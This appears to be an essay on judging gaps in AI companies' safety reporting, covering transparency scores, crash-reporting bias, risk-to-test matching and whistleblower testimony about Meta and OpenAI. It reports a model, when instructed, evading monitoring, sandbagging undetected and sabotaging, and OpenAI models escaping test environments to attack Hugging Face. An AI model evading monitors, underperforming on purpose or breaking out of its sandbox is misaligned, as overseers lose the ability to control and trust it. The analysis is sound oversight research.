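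For the first edition, in 2023, the researchers used only what companies had already published, and the average score was 37. For the second, in 2024, they asked companies to submit reports. Fourteen did, and the average rose to 58. Wan and colleagues report that companies revealed new information on an average of 16.6 indicators each, and that this accounted for much of the improvement. Three of the companies got about half their points from newly revealed information.

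Many of the earlier blanks were therefore facts that companies knew but had not published. A few were blank because the question did not apply. Several companies were asked how they treated the workers who created their training data, and explained that they did not use human labour for this. Similarly, when reviewers of the asthma trials asked why a result for hospital admission was missing, they learned that every patient was already in hospital.

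However, the new information was mainly about labour, computing power and the rules for users, all of which a company can look up. The 2024 exercise shows that asking companies can lead them to disclose information they already have, but it doesn't show that they had many unpublished safety tests.

In 2025 Wan and colleagues contacted 23 companies and scored 13. The average fell back from 58 to about 41, but the drop combines changes in the companies with changes Wan and colleagues made to the indicators. Even among companies scored in both years, losses ranged from two points at Amazon to 37 at Mistral.

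Whether a company cooperates also affects its score, though it isn't the only factor. In 2025 the researchers had to collect the information themselves for six companies, including the three lowest scorers, Mistral, Midjourney and xAI. The three highest scorers, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, all submitted reports. But Anthropic, which like Mistral took part in 2024 and did not submit a report in 2025, lost only five points, while Meta submitted a report and lost 29.

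Wan and colleagues found that developers tend to disclose evaluations of their models' capabilities and risks, but often describe the methods in too little detail for others to repeat them. Only some developers let outside evaluators test a model before release. No company adequately disclosed how much its test questions overlapped with its training data. Without this information, a reader can't tell whether a model passed a test because it is safe or because the questions were in its training data.

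The Future of Life Institute's index grades risk assessment and information sharing separately, which might seem to separate measuring from reporting. This table compares the grades in the institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* and *AI Safety Index Summer 2026*.

| Developer | Risk assessment, December 2025 | Risk assessment, July 2026 | Information sharing, December 2025 | Information sharing, July 2026 |
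|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | B | C+ | A- | B+ |
| OpenAI | B | C+ | B | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C+ | C+ | C | B- |
| Meta | D | D+ | D- | D+ |
| xAI | D | D- | C | D |
| Z.ai | D+ | F | C- | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | D | F | D+ | D |
| DeepSeek | D | F | C- | D- |
| Mistral | Not graded | F | Not graded | D- |

Grades for both risk assessment and information sharing fell at the same six of the eight companies graded both times. These companies may have become worse at both. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports the institute's finding that companies had weakened important safety commitments. But grades would have fallen in much the same way if companies had kept testing and published less, because graders can give little credit for tests they don't know about. An F for risk assessment is therefore weak evidence that a company ran no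 tests.

Comparisons are even harder for agents, AI systems that carry out tasks with some independence, often using tools such as a web browser. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) covers 30 widely used agents and includes separate categories for evaluation and safety. An agent's maker may rely on tests of the underlying model, possibly run by another company. Those tests can't show how the model behaves when it has access to a browser and a user's password. A reader who sees a safety result for the model could easily assume that someone had tested the agent.

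### How the firm that measures most can look worst

A company that looks harder for problems will usually find more of them. If it reports what it finds, it may look more dangerous than a rival that doesn't look. The number of harmful events a company reports depends on more than how many there were:

$$\text{reported events} = \text{actual events} \times \text{share detected} \times \text{share reported}$$

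Suppose two companies' chatbots each have 10,000 conversations that encourage self-harm. One company detects 60% of them and reports 6,000. The other detects 5% and reports 500. Both companies report honestly and their chatbots are equally harmful, but the first appears 12 times worse.

Driver-assistance systems, which steer a car and control its speed while a human supervises, are a similar case. In 2021 the US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), began requiring carmakers to report serious crashes that happened while such a system was on or within 30 seconds of its use. NHTSA counts a crash as serious if it kills someone, sends someone to hospital, sets off an airbag or involves a pedestrian or other vulnerable road user.

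In the first ten months of data, Tesla had about 137 times as many reported crashes as General Motors, but less than six times as many per equipped car. The Drive's *Tesla Autopilot Crashed Much More Than Other Driver-Assist Systems* reported that 273 of the 392 crashes involved Teslas. Honda was next with 90, and General Motors had two. According to The Daily Upside's *Tesla Headlines NHTSA Report on Autonomous Crashes*, Tesla had about 830,000 equipped cars on American roads and General Motors had about 34,000. That works out at about 33 reported crashes per 100,000 cars for Tesla and 6 for General Motors, although a rate based on two crashes is very uncertain.

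Part of the remaining difference could come from how carmakers learn about crashes. Tesla's cars can send crash data to the company over the mobile network. When NHTSA closed its investigation of Tesla's Autopilot system, it reported in *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) that most of the rival companies it questioned relied mainly on customers to file claims. A company that relies on customer claims will miss some crashes and have fewer to report.

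Carmakers can be unaware of even fatal crashes involving their cars. Consumer Reports' *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems* describes two such crashes involving Fords. Ford learned of one, in San Antonio, two weeks later from a social media post, and of the other, in Philadelphia, a month later when federal investigators contacted the company.

Tesla's data also have large gaps. A car can't report a crash if it has no mobile signal or if the crash breaks its antenna. NHTSA found that Tesla largely receives data only when a crash sets off an airbag or a similar explosive safety device, and airbags go off in only 18% of crashes reported to the police. NHTSA also found Autopilot crashes that Tesla's system had not reported to the company. Tesla could therefore look worse than its rivals because it detected more crashes, and still look safer than it was because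 it missed many of its own.

Detection alone could explain the difference between Tesla and General Motors only if the share of crashes Tesla learned of were nearly six times General Motors' share. If Tesla detected 60% of its crashes, General Motors would have to detect only about 11% of its own. This calculation can't establish what happened, but it shows how large a difference in detection someone would have to find before dismissing the comparison. NHTSA concluded that Tesla's data collection did not fully account for its higher number of reports.

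The regulator also examined individual crashes rather than relying on a simple comparison of crash counts. According to NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2024), investigators reviewed 956 Tesla crashes and set aside about half, for example because the other driver was at fault or there wasn't enough information. In 211 of the remaining 467, the front of the car hit something that an attentive driver would have had time to react to. Investigators had enough data on 109 frontal crashes to measure how long the hazard had been visible, and in 59 of these it was visible for at least five seconds. They also drove rival cars and found that Autopilot discouraged drivers from steering, because it switched off its own steering when they did. Tesla recalled about two million cars in December 2023.

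These findings would be just as strong if other carmakers had missed most of their own crashes. Anyone comparing AI developers could likewise examine what went wrong in each published incident before comparing how many each developer has.

If companies must report only the crashes they know about, they have a reason to avoid learning about crashes. Polinsky and Shavell identified a similar problem with compulsory disclosure. To reduce this incentive, Consumer Reports asked NHTSA to make clear that carmakers with the technical ability to receive crash data must identify crashes. NHTSA later revised its order, and in *Transportation Department keeps in place vital car crash reporting program*, Consumer Reports criticised the agency for missing the chance to deal with underreporting. Under the revised order, carmakers no longer have to report a driver-assistance crash just because the car was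 towed, so the number of reports could fall without cars becoming safer.

AI developers face a similar penalty for measuring. In the reports released with their models, Meta gave detailed environmental figures and Anthropic gave none, so the reports provided critics with figures to use only against Meta. Transparency scores partly make up for this, because a company can earn points for disclosing even a bad figure.

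A developer can't look better by measuring less if outsiders run the same test on every model, but outsiders study some models more than others. Reuel and colleagues recorded 134 third-party evaluations of sensitive content for models from Alibaba and only one for the model from G42, a developer in the United Arab Emirates. Researchers will probably know of more faults in Alibaba's models, even if those models are safer.

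## Matching the risks developers name to the studies they report

Researchers can take the list of risks in a developer's own safety framework and check whether the developer has published a test for each one. A developer that names a risk in its framework has already accepted that the risk matters. When researchers instead compare developers with one another, a company that never tested for a risk can reply that its rivals' tests were unnecessary.

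The researcher starts with a table that lists each risk the developer names, how the developer defines it, and what the developer promised to do about it. The researcher then goes through the developer's system cards, papers and other publications, and enters every test beside the risk it measures, whatever the developer calls it. For rows that still have no tests, the researcher searches further and, if possible, asks the developer.

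A company that names fewer risks will have fewer empty rows, and one with no public framework will have no rows at all. The method therefore can't show which company is the most thorough.

### A count across the industry

Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, compared risks with research for the whole industry. They collected 9,439 papers on generative AI, mostly about models that produce text, from January 2020 to March 2025. Each paper had at least one author at one of five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) or six US universities. The researchers searched the titles and abstracts for words such as "safety", "bias" and "evaluation", then used a small OpenAI model to check the matches, which left 1,178 papers on safety and reliability. The model also sorted each paper into one of eight categories, such as alignment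 (getting a model to behave as people intend) or privacy and security.

Researchers ran a separate keyword search for eight high-stakes topics that arise once people use a model. They counted papers in proportion to authorship, so if half of a paper's authors work at OpenAI, OpenAI is credited with half a paper.

| Topic | University papers | Company papers | Share that were safety papers |
|---|---|---|---|
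| Medicine | 53 | 9 | 26% |
| Misinformation | 53 | 8 | 38% |
| Accuracy, including made-up facts | 28 | 24 | 55% |
| Finance | 36 | 9 | 18% |
| Disclosure and auditing | 15 | 7 | 85% |
| Behaviour, such as persuasion and flattery | 16 | 6 | 38% |
| Commercial uses, such as hiring | 16 | 5 | 28% |
| Copyright | 3 | 2 | 94% |

Together these topics account for 4% of company papers and 6% of university papers. These are shares of all the papers on generative AI, most of which have nothing to do with safety. Based on the last column, about 114 of the papers on these topics were safety papers, roughly one in six of the safety papers in the sample.

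Universities produced 2.3 times as many papers as companies overall, but about six times as many on medicine and on misinformation. Companies produced nearly as many as universities on accuracy. A chatbot that makes up facts is harder to sell, so this fits a model designer's remark to Reuel and colleagues that companies favour evaluations that help the product.

Strauss and colleagues left out Anthropic's and OpenAI's system cards, so they would count a test as missing if a company reported it only in a card. Developers now report many tests this way. OpenAI's October 2026 card, *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna*, has sections on health, mental health and hallucinations. Its September card for GPT-6 Astra covers tests of how the model handles emotional reliance in users under 18. Strauss and colleagues had found no papers on the risks of people forming relationships with AI. Both cards came out after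 their count ended, so they don't contradict it, but anyone who repeated the count under the same rules would miss these tests.

The keyword search could also miss research. To find papers on behaviour, Strauss and colleagues searched for terms such as "sycophancy", "addictive", "persuasion" and "reward-hacking" (when a model exploits flaws in how its trainers score it). They had no term for companionship or emotional attachment, so a paper on those subjects would count only if it used one of the other terms. Their data also seem to lack the full version of an OpenAI paper on training models to follow instructions, which has about 13,000 citations, so the search could probably miss lesser-known papers too.

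Strauss and colleagues list persuasion, reward hacking and misinformation among the areas that AI companies themselves consider highest risk. Other topics, such as copyright, come mainly from lawsuits, and a company could still dispute whether they count as safety risks.

Strauss and colleagues think commercial incentives may keep companies from researching harms or publicising what they find, but researchers can't tell the two apart by counting papers. They also cite a report that Google DeepMind may be deliberately publishing less for competitive reasons. If so, some of the missing studies were completed but not published.

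### An earlier count and its empty categories

In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) had already tried a narrower count. They found 80 papers on developing AI safely that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had published between January 2022 and July 2024, and sorted them into 11 approaches drawn from published research agendas and conversations with experts. Of these papers, 31 were about training models with human feedback and 19 were about interpretability, the attempt to understand what happens inside a model.

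Two approaches had no papers. One was multi-agent safety, which concerns harm from AI systems interacting with each other. The other was control, which means preventing a model from doing damage even if it is inclined to act against its developer's wishes.

The zero for multi-agent safety was partly a result of the search method. DeepMind had published relevant work, including Melting Pot, a set of tests for how well AI systems cooperate. Delaney and colleagues knew about this work, but it didn't meet their criteria. Some of the papers had a first author from outside DeepMind, some had no link on the company's website, and some had titles, such as "Melting Pot 2.0", that contained none of the search terms. Delaney and colleagues also corrected an earlier version of their study because faulty code had excluded some papers.

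Developers have since reported work in both areas. In the September 2026 card, OpenAI described instructing GPT-6 Astra to evade the company's monitoring. The model could deliberately do badly on tests without being detected, and could sometimes carry out sabotage tasks that the monitors missed. These are tests of control, but a count limited to papers would omit them. On multi-agent safety, Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) covers evaluations of seven risks, including collusion. The laboratory wasn't among the three companies in the count, so its work doesn't fill their gap, but it suggests that such a test was feasible by 2025.

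Because companies don't publish everything, Delaney and colleagues also asked what companies stood to gain from each approach, in reputation, regulatory compliance, or more useful products. They identified three approaches, including multi-agent safety, that had few or no papers and that companies seemed unlikely to gain much more reason to pursue. Control was not among them, so OpenAI's later tests of control are consistent with the forecast, though they are only one case. The analysis also suggests that a low count of papers could be misleading for robustness, which they think companies are especially likely to keep private because a paper on how a model resists attacks could help attackers.

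### What OpenAI promises for each risk

A researcher studying a single developer can include system cards and check exactly what the company promised. In its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI makes different promises for different kinds of risk. It promises to measure three "Tracked Categories" (biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI self-improvement) for every release the framework covers, and to publish information about the results for major releases. It also has five "Research Categories", including nuclear weapons, a model copying itself and resisting shutdown, and sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test). For these, it promises to work on better tests and to share summaries of its findings "where feasible".

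An empty row therefore means different things for different risks. Suppose a card for a major new model had no result on cyberattacks. If OpenAI had followed its framework, it would have run the test, so the row would belong in ORBIT category G, for outcomes that researchers probably measured and withheld. If the card had no result on a model copying itself, that row would more likely belong in category H, for outcomes that researchers probably never measured.

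OpenAI tracks a risk only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. The list of tracked risks therefore leaves out any risk that nobody yet knows how to measure. The research categories partly make up for this, but the gaps this list is most likely to hide are those where the research can't be done.

### Two developers' risks and results

In May 2026, OpenAI published a second framework, the *Frontier Governance Framework* (OpenAI, 2026), on how its practices align with new legal requirements in California and the European Union. The framework lists four "systemic" risks, including harmful manipulation.

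The table below compares risks from both OpenAI frameworks with OpenAI's recent results. The results for cyberattacks, weapons and self-improvement are for GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, and thezvi quotes them in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. The sandbagging result is for the earlier GPT-6 Astra. The Anthropic rows come from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September.

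| Developer | Risk | What the developer reports | Gap and ORBIT category |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Cyberattacks | Meets the Critical threshold | None |
| OpenAI | Biological and chemical weapons | Meets the High threshold | None |
| OpenAI | AI self-improvement | Meets the High threshold | None |
| OpenAI | Sandbagging | The model can do it undetected | None for ability |
| OpenAI | Nuclear weapons | No one can fully study this outside a classified setting | Full study: H |
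| OpenAI | Harmful manipulation | Approach is at an early stage | Estimate of severity and probability: I |
| Anthropic | Chemical and biological weapons | Has the capability level for known weapons, but not for novel ones | None |
| Anthropic | Automated AI research | The model is far from replacing its researchers | None |
| Anthropic | Misalignment | The risk of catastrophic harm is low | None |
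| Anthropic | Influence operations | The model is more capable than Opus 5 in a simulated campaign | None |

The gap on manipulation is in category I, for outcomes that researchers clearly didn't measure, because OpenAI lists the risks whose severity and probability it currently estimates, and manipulation isn't one of them. The category applies only to that estimate. OpenAI may have other results on manipulation that it hasn't published.

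The nuclear gap is less certain. OpenAI argues that it can't fully study how much a model would help someone build a working weapon, because the necessary expertise is classified. It does test whether its models refuse dangerous requests. It could still have done a full study in secret with a government, so category H is a safer choice than category I.

A risk with a matching study may still be only partly covered. OpenAI defines sandbagging as both the ability and the propensity to do badly on purpose. It notes that its findings on how well GPT-6 Astra evades monitoring come largely from tests in which the model was told to evade it. Those tests show what the model can do when instructed, but much less about how often it would do so unprompted.

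The row for biological and chemical weapons combines two dangers. OpenAI's framework prioritizes biological tests and uses them as indicators for the whole category. A card with no separate test for chemical weapons would be consistent with the framework, but the High rating would be weak evidence about chemical weapons.

Anthropic has no gaps in the table partly because its list of risks was taken from its own card. A company is likely to mention a risk in a card when it has a result to report, so such a list will have few empty rows. A stricter check would look for risks that appear in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the safety framework on which the card is based, but not in the card.

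The card's summary is also too brief to fill in some rows. In it, Anthropic ranks Opus 5.5 against two other models at running influence operations but gives no scores, so a reader would have to check the rest of the card before deciding that the data were missing. For its overall judgement on misalignment, Anthropic refers readers to a separate Risk Report from August, the month before it released the model.

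A table like this goes out of date quickly. Goel reports in *Anthropic launches Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 with faster AI capabilities* that Anthropic launched two newer models in November 2026 and said it had tested them extensively before release. The frameworks change too. In August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was revising its Preparedness Framework. Two weeks later, OpenAI rated Astra as Critical in *Path to Astra* and still linked to the framework's April 2025 update. A researcher should compare each card with the framework in force when the company released the model.

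### How persuasion left the list and partly returned

In the first version of its framework, from late 2023, OpenAI promised to build evaluations for several tracked risks, including persuasion. In April 2025, it announced in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) that it would stop tracking persuasion under the framework. It would instead rely on its Model Spec (its published rules for how models should behave), limits on using its products for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

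OpenAI said it made the change because the framework covers only severe harm, which it defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The company said persuasion did not fit its criteria, and that many of the problems needed solutions across society, such as ways to trace the origin of AI-generated content. It also said it was still studying how persuasive its models are and how they affect users emotionally. After the change, leaving a persuasion test out of a card would no longer break a commitment under the framework.

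The alternatives OpenAI listed are poor substitutes for a measurement. The Model Spec sets out how a model should behave, but OpenAI's models may not follow it. When OpenAI revised the document in October 2026, it acknowledged that current models did not yet fully reflect the new version, according to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*. Investigations of misuse can uncover people running propaganda campaigns, but they miss anyone who avoids detection, and they don't measure how many people a campaign persuaded.

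In May 2026, OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework brought back much of the subject of persuasion under the name "harmful manipulation", which includes influence operations and election interference. The framework also set a lower bar for severe harm, counting a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses. But OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation "exploratory" and thinks monitoring after release may work better than testing a model beforehand. A researcher using OpenAI's main framework would have expected a persuasion test in 2024 but not in late 2025, even if the company ran exactly the same tests in both years.

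OpenAI has a reasonable argument for monitoring, since the success of a propaganda campaign depends on the audience and on whether anyone stops it. But monitoring can't provide a warning before the model is in use, and other developers have tested for the risk earlier. Anthropic scored how effectively a version of Opus 5.5 with reduced safety training could plan and run a simulated covert influence campaign. The Shanghai laboratory also evaluated persuasion and manipulation. Neither test proves that a model would sway real voters, but both show that some testing is possible before release.

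Calling the removal of persuasion strategic non-collection would require evidence that OpenAI expected unwelcome results. Outside research gives some reason to think it might have. Strauss and colleagues cite evaluations by Phuong and colleagues in which persuasion scored as the highest risk among the capabilities tested. However, OpenAI also moved nuclear weapons from its tracked risks to its research categories in the same revision, and explained both changes with general criteria. The public record supports the complaint that OpenAI weakened its commitment to measure persuasion, but does not establish why.

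### When a promised test depends on conditions

Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a chosen set of examples. Someone could use it to stop a model from refusing dangerous requests, so tests of the original model may understate the danger. Under OpenAI's framework, criticizing a developer's card for not including a test of a fine-tuned version would be justified only in some cases.

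Once OpenAI releases a model's weights (the numbers that make up the model), anyone can fine-tune it. The company gives a planned release of weights as an example of when its tests should include fine-tuning, so leaving out that test would be a serious departure from the framework.

The promise is weaker if OpenAI keeps the weights and lets customers fine-tune an existing model through its own service. It then has to apply the framework again if the change means its earlier reports are "no longer reasonably applicable". An internal committee, the Safety Advisory Group, decides unclear cases. If OpenAI publishes no new test, outsiders can't tell whether the committee judged the old reports good enough or was never asked.

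OpenAI also fine-tunes its own models to make new ones. If the original was below the High threshold, the new model will "ordinarily" need no additional safety measures, unless there is reason to think it is significantly more capable. If a critic found no separate tests of such a model, OpenAI could fairly cite this rule. It could not cite it for a model made from GPT-6 Astra, which is well above that threshold.

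The version of the model that a company tests also matters. OpenAI's framework calls for testing a version that almost never refuses for safety reasons, to approximate what a determined attacker could get from the model. Anthropic used a similar version in its influence test. If a company tested only the ordinary product, a low score might mean the model refused to help, and the researcher would still have no evidence of what it could do without that safeguard.

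### Ordinary reasons for an empty row

Companies sometimes name risks that their current models are too weak to pose, and a test for such a risk may not exist yet or may reveal little. This explanation for a missing study is more convincing if the company named the risk in advance and reported on it once it became relevant. OpenAI made self-improvement a separate tracked risk in April 2025, and in November 2026 it reported that GPT-6.2 Astra was its first externally released model to reach the High threshold. If a company keeps describing a risk as a future concern while its models improve, the explanation becomes less convincing each year.

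A company may also withhold results for security reasons. OpenAI reserves the right to redact or summarise its disclosures to protect safety or intellectual property. Delaney and colleagues mention two possible reasons for not publishing, which are that the results could benefit foreign governments and that nobody wanted to write the paper. A company can keep a sensitive result private while disclosing that it ran the test. The row would then belong in ORBIT category D, for outcomes that researchers analysed without reporting a result, and outsiders would know that a result existed for a regulator to request.

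Developers also drop tests that have stopped being useful. OpenAI used to report two tests of prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions for a model in material such as a web page. It dropped both from the GPT-6 Astra card, explaining that recent models do so well on them that the results no longer distinguish between models. The card reports results from other prompt injection tests, so readers can see that the company still measures the risk.

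Often the result is public but in an unexpected place. OpenAI added information about GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna as an appendix to the card for GPT-6 Astra, so a reader who looked only for a card named after either model could have missed it. Readers can also miss research papers that are filed under unexpected labels. Strauss and colleagues used a model to sort papers, and it put several studies of sycophancy and persuasion under alignment and other headings, so they had to gather these studies with a separate search.

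Researchers can resolve many of these cases by searching for what a test would measure instead of the name of the risk. For manipulation, that would include studies of flattery, emotional reliance, election interference and influence campaigns. If they still find nothing, they need someone who knows which tests the company ran. OpenAI's framework allows employees to request a summary of test results, with limits for highly sensitive information, so people outside the testing team may also know whether a result exists.

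## What insiders can establish

When a company considers a safety study and decides against it, outsiders rarely find out. No publication or register entry exists for the study, and a researcher who matches risks to tests sees only that a risk has no matching test. But employees may remember who proposed the study, who turned it down and what reason they gave.

Cayce Savage, who used to research children's safety in virtual reality (VR) at Meta, described such a case to the US Senate in September 2025. She had proposed Project Horton, a study of better ways to tell the ages of people using Meta's VR headsets, which let users meet in a simulated world. In the hearing record, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Hidden Harms* (2026), she confirmed that Meta's chief technology officer had approved the project and that it had more than $1 million in funding. She said Meta then cancelled it without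 explanation.

### How much weight to give a witness

Insiders can misremember, exaggerate or pass on gossip. Before relying on an insider's account, a researcher should check what the insider saw, whether they were well placed to know, how specific the account is, whether documents or other people support it, and what the insider stands to gain.

An insider may have first-hand knowledge of only part of an account. Savage knew that she had proposed Project Horton and that it never ran. When senators asked who could have overruled the chief technology officer, she said that, to her knowledge, only Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, could have. She inferred this from the company's hierarchy and didn't claim to have seen him do it.

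When an insider names a study, the company can respond to a specific claim. In *Questions for the Record for Cayce Savage* (2025), her written replies to senators, Savage quotes Meta's response to The Washington Post, which had reported the allegations. Meta said the leaders of its VR research team had decided not to go ahead with Project Horton, and gave their reasons. The two sides therefore agree that Meta considered the study and did not run it, but disagree about why. At the hearing, by contrast, Senator Amy Klobuchar asked the other witness, Jason Sattizahn, whether he believed Meta had stopped child safety projects because it did not want to know the results. He said yes, alleging strategic non-collection without identifying a project that anyone could check.

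Dates help too, because a company's stated reason has to fit what it knew at the time. *Meta Suppressed Research on Kids in VR*, Overturned's newsletter summary of the Post's report, puts the cancellation of Project Horton at the end of 2022.

Savage and Sattizahn were well placed to know which VR safety studies existed. For a time, Savage was the only researcher studying whether Meta's VR software was safe for children. Sattizahn was the only one working across all of that software on "integrity", the industry's word for preventing abuse such as fraud and harassment. If their colleagues had measured how often children were harmed in VR, one of them would probably have heard about it.

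Documents written before a dispute are especially useful because hindsight can't have changed them. In an internal guide quoted by Savage, Meta told staff to weigh openness against the risks of "conducting and sharing research on sensitive topics and populations". The word "conducting" suggests that Meta saw a risk in doing the research as well as in sharing it. The guide doesn't show that Meta refused any particular study.

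Several witnesses provide stronger evidence than one if they learned what they know separately. Suppose a witness is three times as likely to report that a company refused a study when it did refuse as when it didn't. One such report should raise a reader's confidence that the refusal happened from 50% to 75%. A matching report from a second witness who saw it separately raises that to 90%, but one from someone who only heard about it from the first witness adds nothing.

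Six current and former employees made the disclosure about Meta, and their accounts are partly independent. In *Questions for the Record for Jason Sattizahn* (2025), Sattizahn writes that they had worked across Meta's hardware and software, so they are unlikely to be describing a single bad manager. But Whistleblower Aid (2025) represents all six, and Savage says she often discussed interference by Meta's lawyers with her colleagues, so they may have influenced one another's accounts.

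Motive is harder to use. Senator Charles Grassley told the hearing that Meta fired Sattizahn six months after he raised concerns about its compliance with children's privacy law, and that a performance review earlier that year had said he exceeded expectations. The firing may have given Sattizahn a grievance, but an honest employee whose company retaliated would have the same one. Meta's spokespeople also have a motive. Statements that don't help the speaker's case are more useful. Sattizahn readily accepts that Meta has done research on VR safety, and says that he and the other whistleblowers carried out many of the studies.

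### What Meta's researchers said was missing

The hearing's title refers to "buried" research, but Savage and Sattizahn described evidence in several different states.

| Evidence | What the witnesses said happened | State |
|---|---|---|
| Share of children in VR who come to harm | Meta did not let Savage study it | Never collected |
| Better ways to identify users' ages | Meta approved Project Horton, then cancelled it | Never collected |
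| Whether VR content suited children aged 10 to 12 | Meta did no research on this before deciding to admit them | Never collected before the decision |
| Emotional and psychological harm to users | A lawyer had Sattizahn remove the survey questions | Collected, then stopped |
| An interview about children in Germany | Meta ordered researchers to erase it | Collected, then destroyed |
| Findings in internal reports | Lawyers softened them or took them out | Collected, then partly hidden |

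Savage told senators that she wished she could say what percentage of children were harmed in VR. In her *Statement of Cayce Savage* (2025), she adds that Meta had told her not to investigate which kinds of harm children were experiencing. She still learned something about this from public reviews of VR apps, what she saw in VR herself, and what teenagers and parents told her. These sources can show that a harm occurs, but not what percentage of children were harmed, because nobody knows how many children used the apps without a problem.

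Meta lowered the minimum age for its headsets from 13 to 10 through an effort called Project Salsa. Savage says that before the decision, Meta had studied whether the hardware, but not the content, suited younger children, although she and other researchers had warned about the gap. She also says Meta's lawyers never allowed her to do research with children under 13, even for this project. Meta told the Post it had consulted children and their parents while creating accounts for the new age group. Both statements could be true if another team did the consulting or if Meta did it after the decision.

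The removed survey questions are the clearest case of possible strategic non-collection. In the *Written Statement of Jason Sattizahn* (2025), Sattizahn reports that he asked VR users about emotional and psychological harm and found that harm in VR caused anxiety or stress for 47% of women and 23% of men. He says Meta then removed all such questions from his research because it considered the answers too "risky" to know. If his account is accurate, Meta could measure these harms, had reason to expect an unwelcome result, and stopped for that reason.

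Sattizahn names the lawyer who gave the instruction and says that when he objected, she replied, "I know, this is ridiculous, but we have to do it." The name and the quote make his account easier to check, because investigators could ask her about it. But the remark doesn't include a reason for the instruction. A lawyer might say the same about a privacy rule she found excessive, so the case for strategic non-collection depends on Sattizahn's separate statement that Meta thought the data was too risky.

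### Evidence that someone destroyed

PBS (2025) summarised the Post's account of an interview that Sattizahn's team conducted in Germany. In the interview, a teenage boy said that strangers had sexually propositioned him and his younger brother through Meta's headsets. Sattizahn said his supervisor ordered the recording deleted, and the final report did not include the allegation.

Destroyed evidence differs from uncollected evidence because someone did the research, and from unreported evidence because nobody can now order the company to hand over the result. If the notes are gone too, the memories of the people who were there may be all that is left, which makes their testimony more important and harder to check.

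Meta neither confirmed nor directly disputed the deletion. It said any such deletion would have been meant to comply with US and European privacy laws, which it said require companies to erase information collected from children under 13 without a parent's verifiable consent. Savage and Sattizahn reply that those laws did not apply, because the team had not interviewed the younger boy or recorded anything that identified him, and that his mother had consented in any case. Both are researchers, so their account of the interview is more reliable than their reading of the law. Even if the law required Meta to erase the recording, that wouldn't obviously explain why the final report left out the allegation, which it could have described without identifying the family.

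Sattizahn also alleges that Meta had outside contractors keep reports of harm to users, so that the company could claim not to know about them. Such reports would exist, but a search of Meta's own files might not find them.

### What Meta denies

Meta rejected the disclosure as a few examples "stitched together to fit a predetermined and false narrative". It said it had no blanket ban on research about children under 13 and had produced research on young people's safety in VR. A spokesperson said Meta had approved almost 180 studies on safety and well-being in VR since 2022.

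Neither witness alleges a blanket ban on safety research or a complete absence of it, so these replies mostly answer claims they did not make. Savage points out that an approved study may never take place, as happened with Project Horton. Meta could rebut her main claim with one study that measured the share of children harmed in VR, but a count of approved studies doesn't show whether Meta has one.

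Meta's account of its lawyers' role contradicts what the witnesses say. Meta says its lawyers give advice but never edit results, and that research leaders decide which studies to pursue. Savage says she and many of her colleagues repeatedly saw lawyers reject studies and edit results. Sattizahn says lawyers edited nearly every report he published inside the company after 2021, the year an earlier whistleblower, Frances Haugen, disclosed Meta's research on teenagers' mental health. The two accounts are compatible only if everyone treated the lawyers' advice as an order, and Savage says research managers repeatedly told her team to defer to the lawyers.

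Meta said it cancelled Project Horton because it was already developing tools for parents and a scheme that asked users to confirm their dates of birth. Savage replies that Meta had already released the parental tools when it formally approved the project, so they can't have changed the case for it. She also says she proposed the study because users often give a false date of birth. If she is right about the timing, the parental tools don't explain the cancellation, but that wouldn't show that Meta feared the result. She believes it did, because better information about age would have forced it to close many accounts. Sattizahn says a research director told him much the same about age data in general, but neither witness describes hearing anyone give this as the reason for cancelling Project Horton.

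Meta also disputes what one instruction meant. A researcher swore that he thought a lawyer was telling him to avoid data that could "implicate the company in future engagements with regulators". Meta said the lawyer was only keeping the study to its approved purpose, which did not include collecting information about children under 13. The researcher can report what the lawyer told him, but he had to infer the lawyer's reason.

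The week after the hearing, several senators wrote to Meta to ask about its procedures for reviewing research proposals (Senator Blackburn's office, *Blackburn Leads Bipartisan Colleagues in Demanding Answers from Meta*, 2025). Those procedures and earlier drafts of the reports would be a better test of whether lawyers could veto a study than more testimony from either side.

### Warnings about monitoring at OpenAI

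In 2026, The New York Times reported that two OpenAI employees had written to top executives about poor monitoring during tests of the company's newest models. In the version DT Next reprinted, the executives answered that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so OpenAI could release the models on time. The employees said the company added no security measures in response. Months later, OpenAI's models broke out of their testing environments and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

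This is good evidence because reporters saw the messages, so the story doesn't depend entirely on memory. The employees also wrote them before the attack, when they couldn't have known that events would seem to prove them right.

The evidence about what was missing is weaker. The article doesn't identify the tests or describe the monitoring that the employees wanted, and "not being appropriately monitored" could mean that OpenAI kept no records or that too few people read them. The article also reports that OpenAI later reviewed its models' behaviour and found cases of unauthorised internet access that it had missed at the time, which it could hardly have done without some record of what the models did. At least part of the gap was therefore data that nobody had analysed.

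OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the company was committed to safety, took reports of security problems seriously and had internal channels for raising them. He acknowledged "a need to move faster" and said OpenAI had slowed some of its development. In his quoted remarks, he did not deny that the employees sent the emails or that executives answered as described.

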